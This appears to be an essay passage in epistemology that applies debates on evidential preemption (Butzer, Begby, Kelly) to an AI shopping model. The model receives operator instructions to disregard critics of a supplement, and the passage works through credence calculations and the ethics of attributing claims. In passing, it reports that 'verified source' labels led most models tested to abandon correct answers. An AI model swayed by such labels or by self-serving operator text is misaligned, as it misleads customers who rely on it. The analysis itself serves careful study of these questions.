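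Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the warning has no force of its own. Suppose a passer-by tells me it is 2 PM and adds that others may say it is 4 PM. I should trust her less than if she had only told me the time, because I have learned that people disagree about it. Begby had already said that such cases lack a backstory about why the others would be wrong. He thinks his strongest case is one where I have good reason to trust the speaker and know nothing about her opponent.

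Butzer answers that even then the warning only changes *when* I take the disagreement into account. Suppose I start at even odds, the trusted speaker's claim has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the unknown opponent's denial counts 2 to 1 against it. Without a warning, my credence rises to 0.9, then falls to about 0.82 when I hear the opponent. If the speaker warns me and I am sure that the opponent will deny the claim, I should go straight to 0.82. My credence then won't change when the opponent speaks, because I have already counted his denial, whereas if I stayed at 0.9 I would never count it.

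The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose objections Butzer discusses, imagines two equally good experts who each warn listeners against the other. A coin toss decides which expert a listener meets first. It would be irrational to let the coin toss decide what the listener believes, and Begby agrees about this case. An operator normally has the first expert's position without any coin toss, because its standing instructions normally come first in the input.

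Butzer seems right about bare warnings, but some warnings come with a reason. The shop might write: "Other websites still list our old recipe, which contained soy. We removed the soy in March." This explains why those websites would mention soy whether or not the capsules contain any now, so it is an ordinary undercutting defeater, and the shop is in a good position to know it. The model should generally believe it, though it should still tell a customer with a soy allergy to check the bottle. (Butzer leaves aside warnings that try to discredit the other sources.)

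The line about capsules that don't work gives no such reason. A shop could write it whether or not its critics were right, so the model shouldn't give the critics' evidence any less weight. The line might even be evidence that the capsules don't work. If shops with useless capsules are twice as likely to add it as shops with effective ones, the model's credence that the capsules work should fall from 0.024 to about 0.012.

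Preemptionists have no reason to side with the shop here. In Grundmann's version of preemptionism, other experts' opinions still count, and the shop's interest in sales is a reason not to defer to it.

"Disregard them" could also mean "don't bring them up", which is an order about conduct. The model can usually follow that by not volunteering bad reviews, even if it still believes them. But if a customer asks whether she can take the capsules with her blood pressure tablets, and the model has information that a regulator has warned against it, keeping quiet could injure her.

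Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* describes how echo chambers discredit outsiders and so leave their members too dependent on approved sources inside. A model that gets all its documents from one operator, with a standing warning against everyone else, is in a similar position. Unlike a person who grew up in an echo chamber, though, the model got most of its knowledge from outside. It would lose this advantage if it let the operator's text replace that knowledge on every question the text covers.

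### Attribution

A model can often use the operator's text without vouching for it by saying where a claim comes from, for example "According to the company's guide, the capsules cure insomnia". This matters because many customers defer to the model.

Suppose a customer also starts with a credence of 0.02 that the capsules cure insomnia, and thinks the model is right 95 per cent of the time. If the model tells her in its own voice that they work, she gives the shop's advertising the trust she has in the model, multiplying her odds by 19 and ending up at about 0.28. If it tells her that the company's guide makes this claim, she can give the claim the weight she gives advertising, and with the ratio of 1.2 her credence rises only to about 0.024.

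Attribution also helps her avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she has already read on the bottle that most people feel the effect within a week. If the model repeats the claim as its own, she may take it as independent support, although the same marketing department wrote both the label and the guide. If the model names the guide as its source, she can see that she has no new evidence.

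She can't normally read the shop's standing instructions either. Lange wants people to reconsider their deference to an AI system when there is evidence that it is biased, and a phrase like "the company's guide says" may be the only such evidence she gets.

But an attributed statement can be accurate and still mislead. Someone who asks a model whether a product works will assume it would mention any good reason to doubt it. If the model has learned that the capsules did no better than a placebo in trials, and answers only that the company's guide recommends them for insomnia, she will probably take this as mild evidence that they work. The model should tell her about the trials as well. If the shop has forbidden it to contradict the guide, it can at least say it can't advise on whether the capsules work and suggest that she ask a pharmacist. An operator's authority over the model's conduct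 can plausibly justify that silence, but it is much harder to see how it could justify a misleading answer.

The description of a source can mislead too. "A sleep guide recommends these capsules" leaves out that the guide's publisher sells them. "A verified source" is worse, since labels like that led most of the models Kumar and Chopra tested to give up correct answers. With the returns policy, naming the source can instead create needless doubt. "According to the company's guide, you have 30 days" could make a customer wonder whether she really does, when the policy settles the matter and the model could simply tell her.

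Attribution helps less when the model has to act. If a customer asks it to pick something under $30 for her insomnia and put it in her basket, it can't leave her to judge the guide. To choose well, it has to use its own credence of 0.024.
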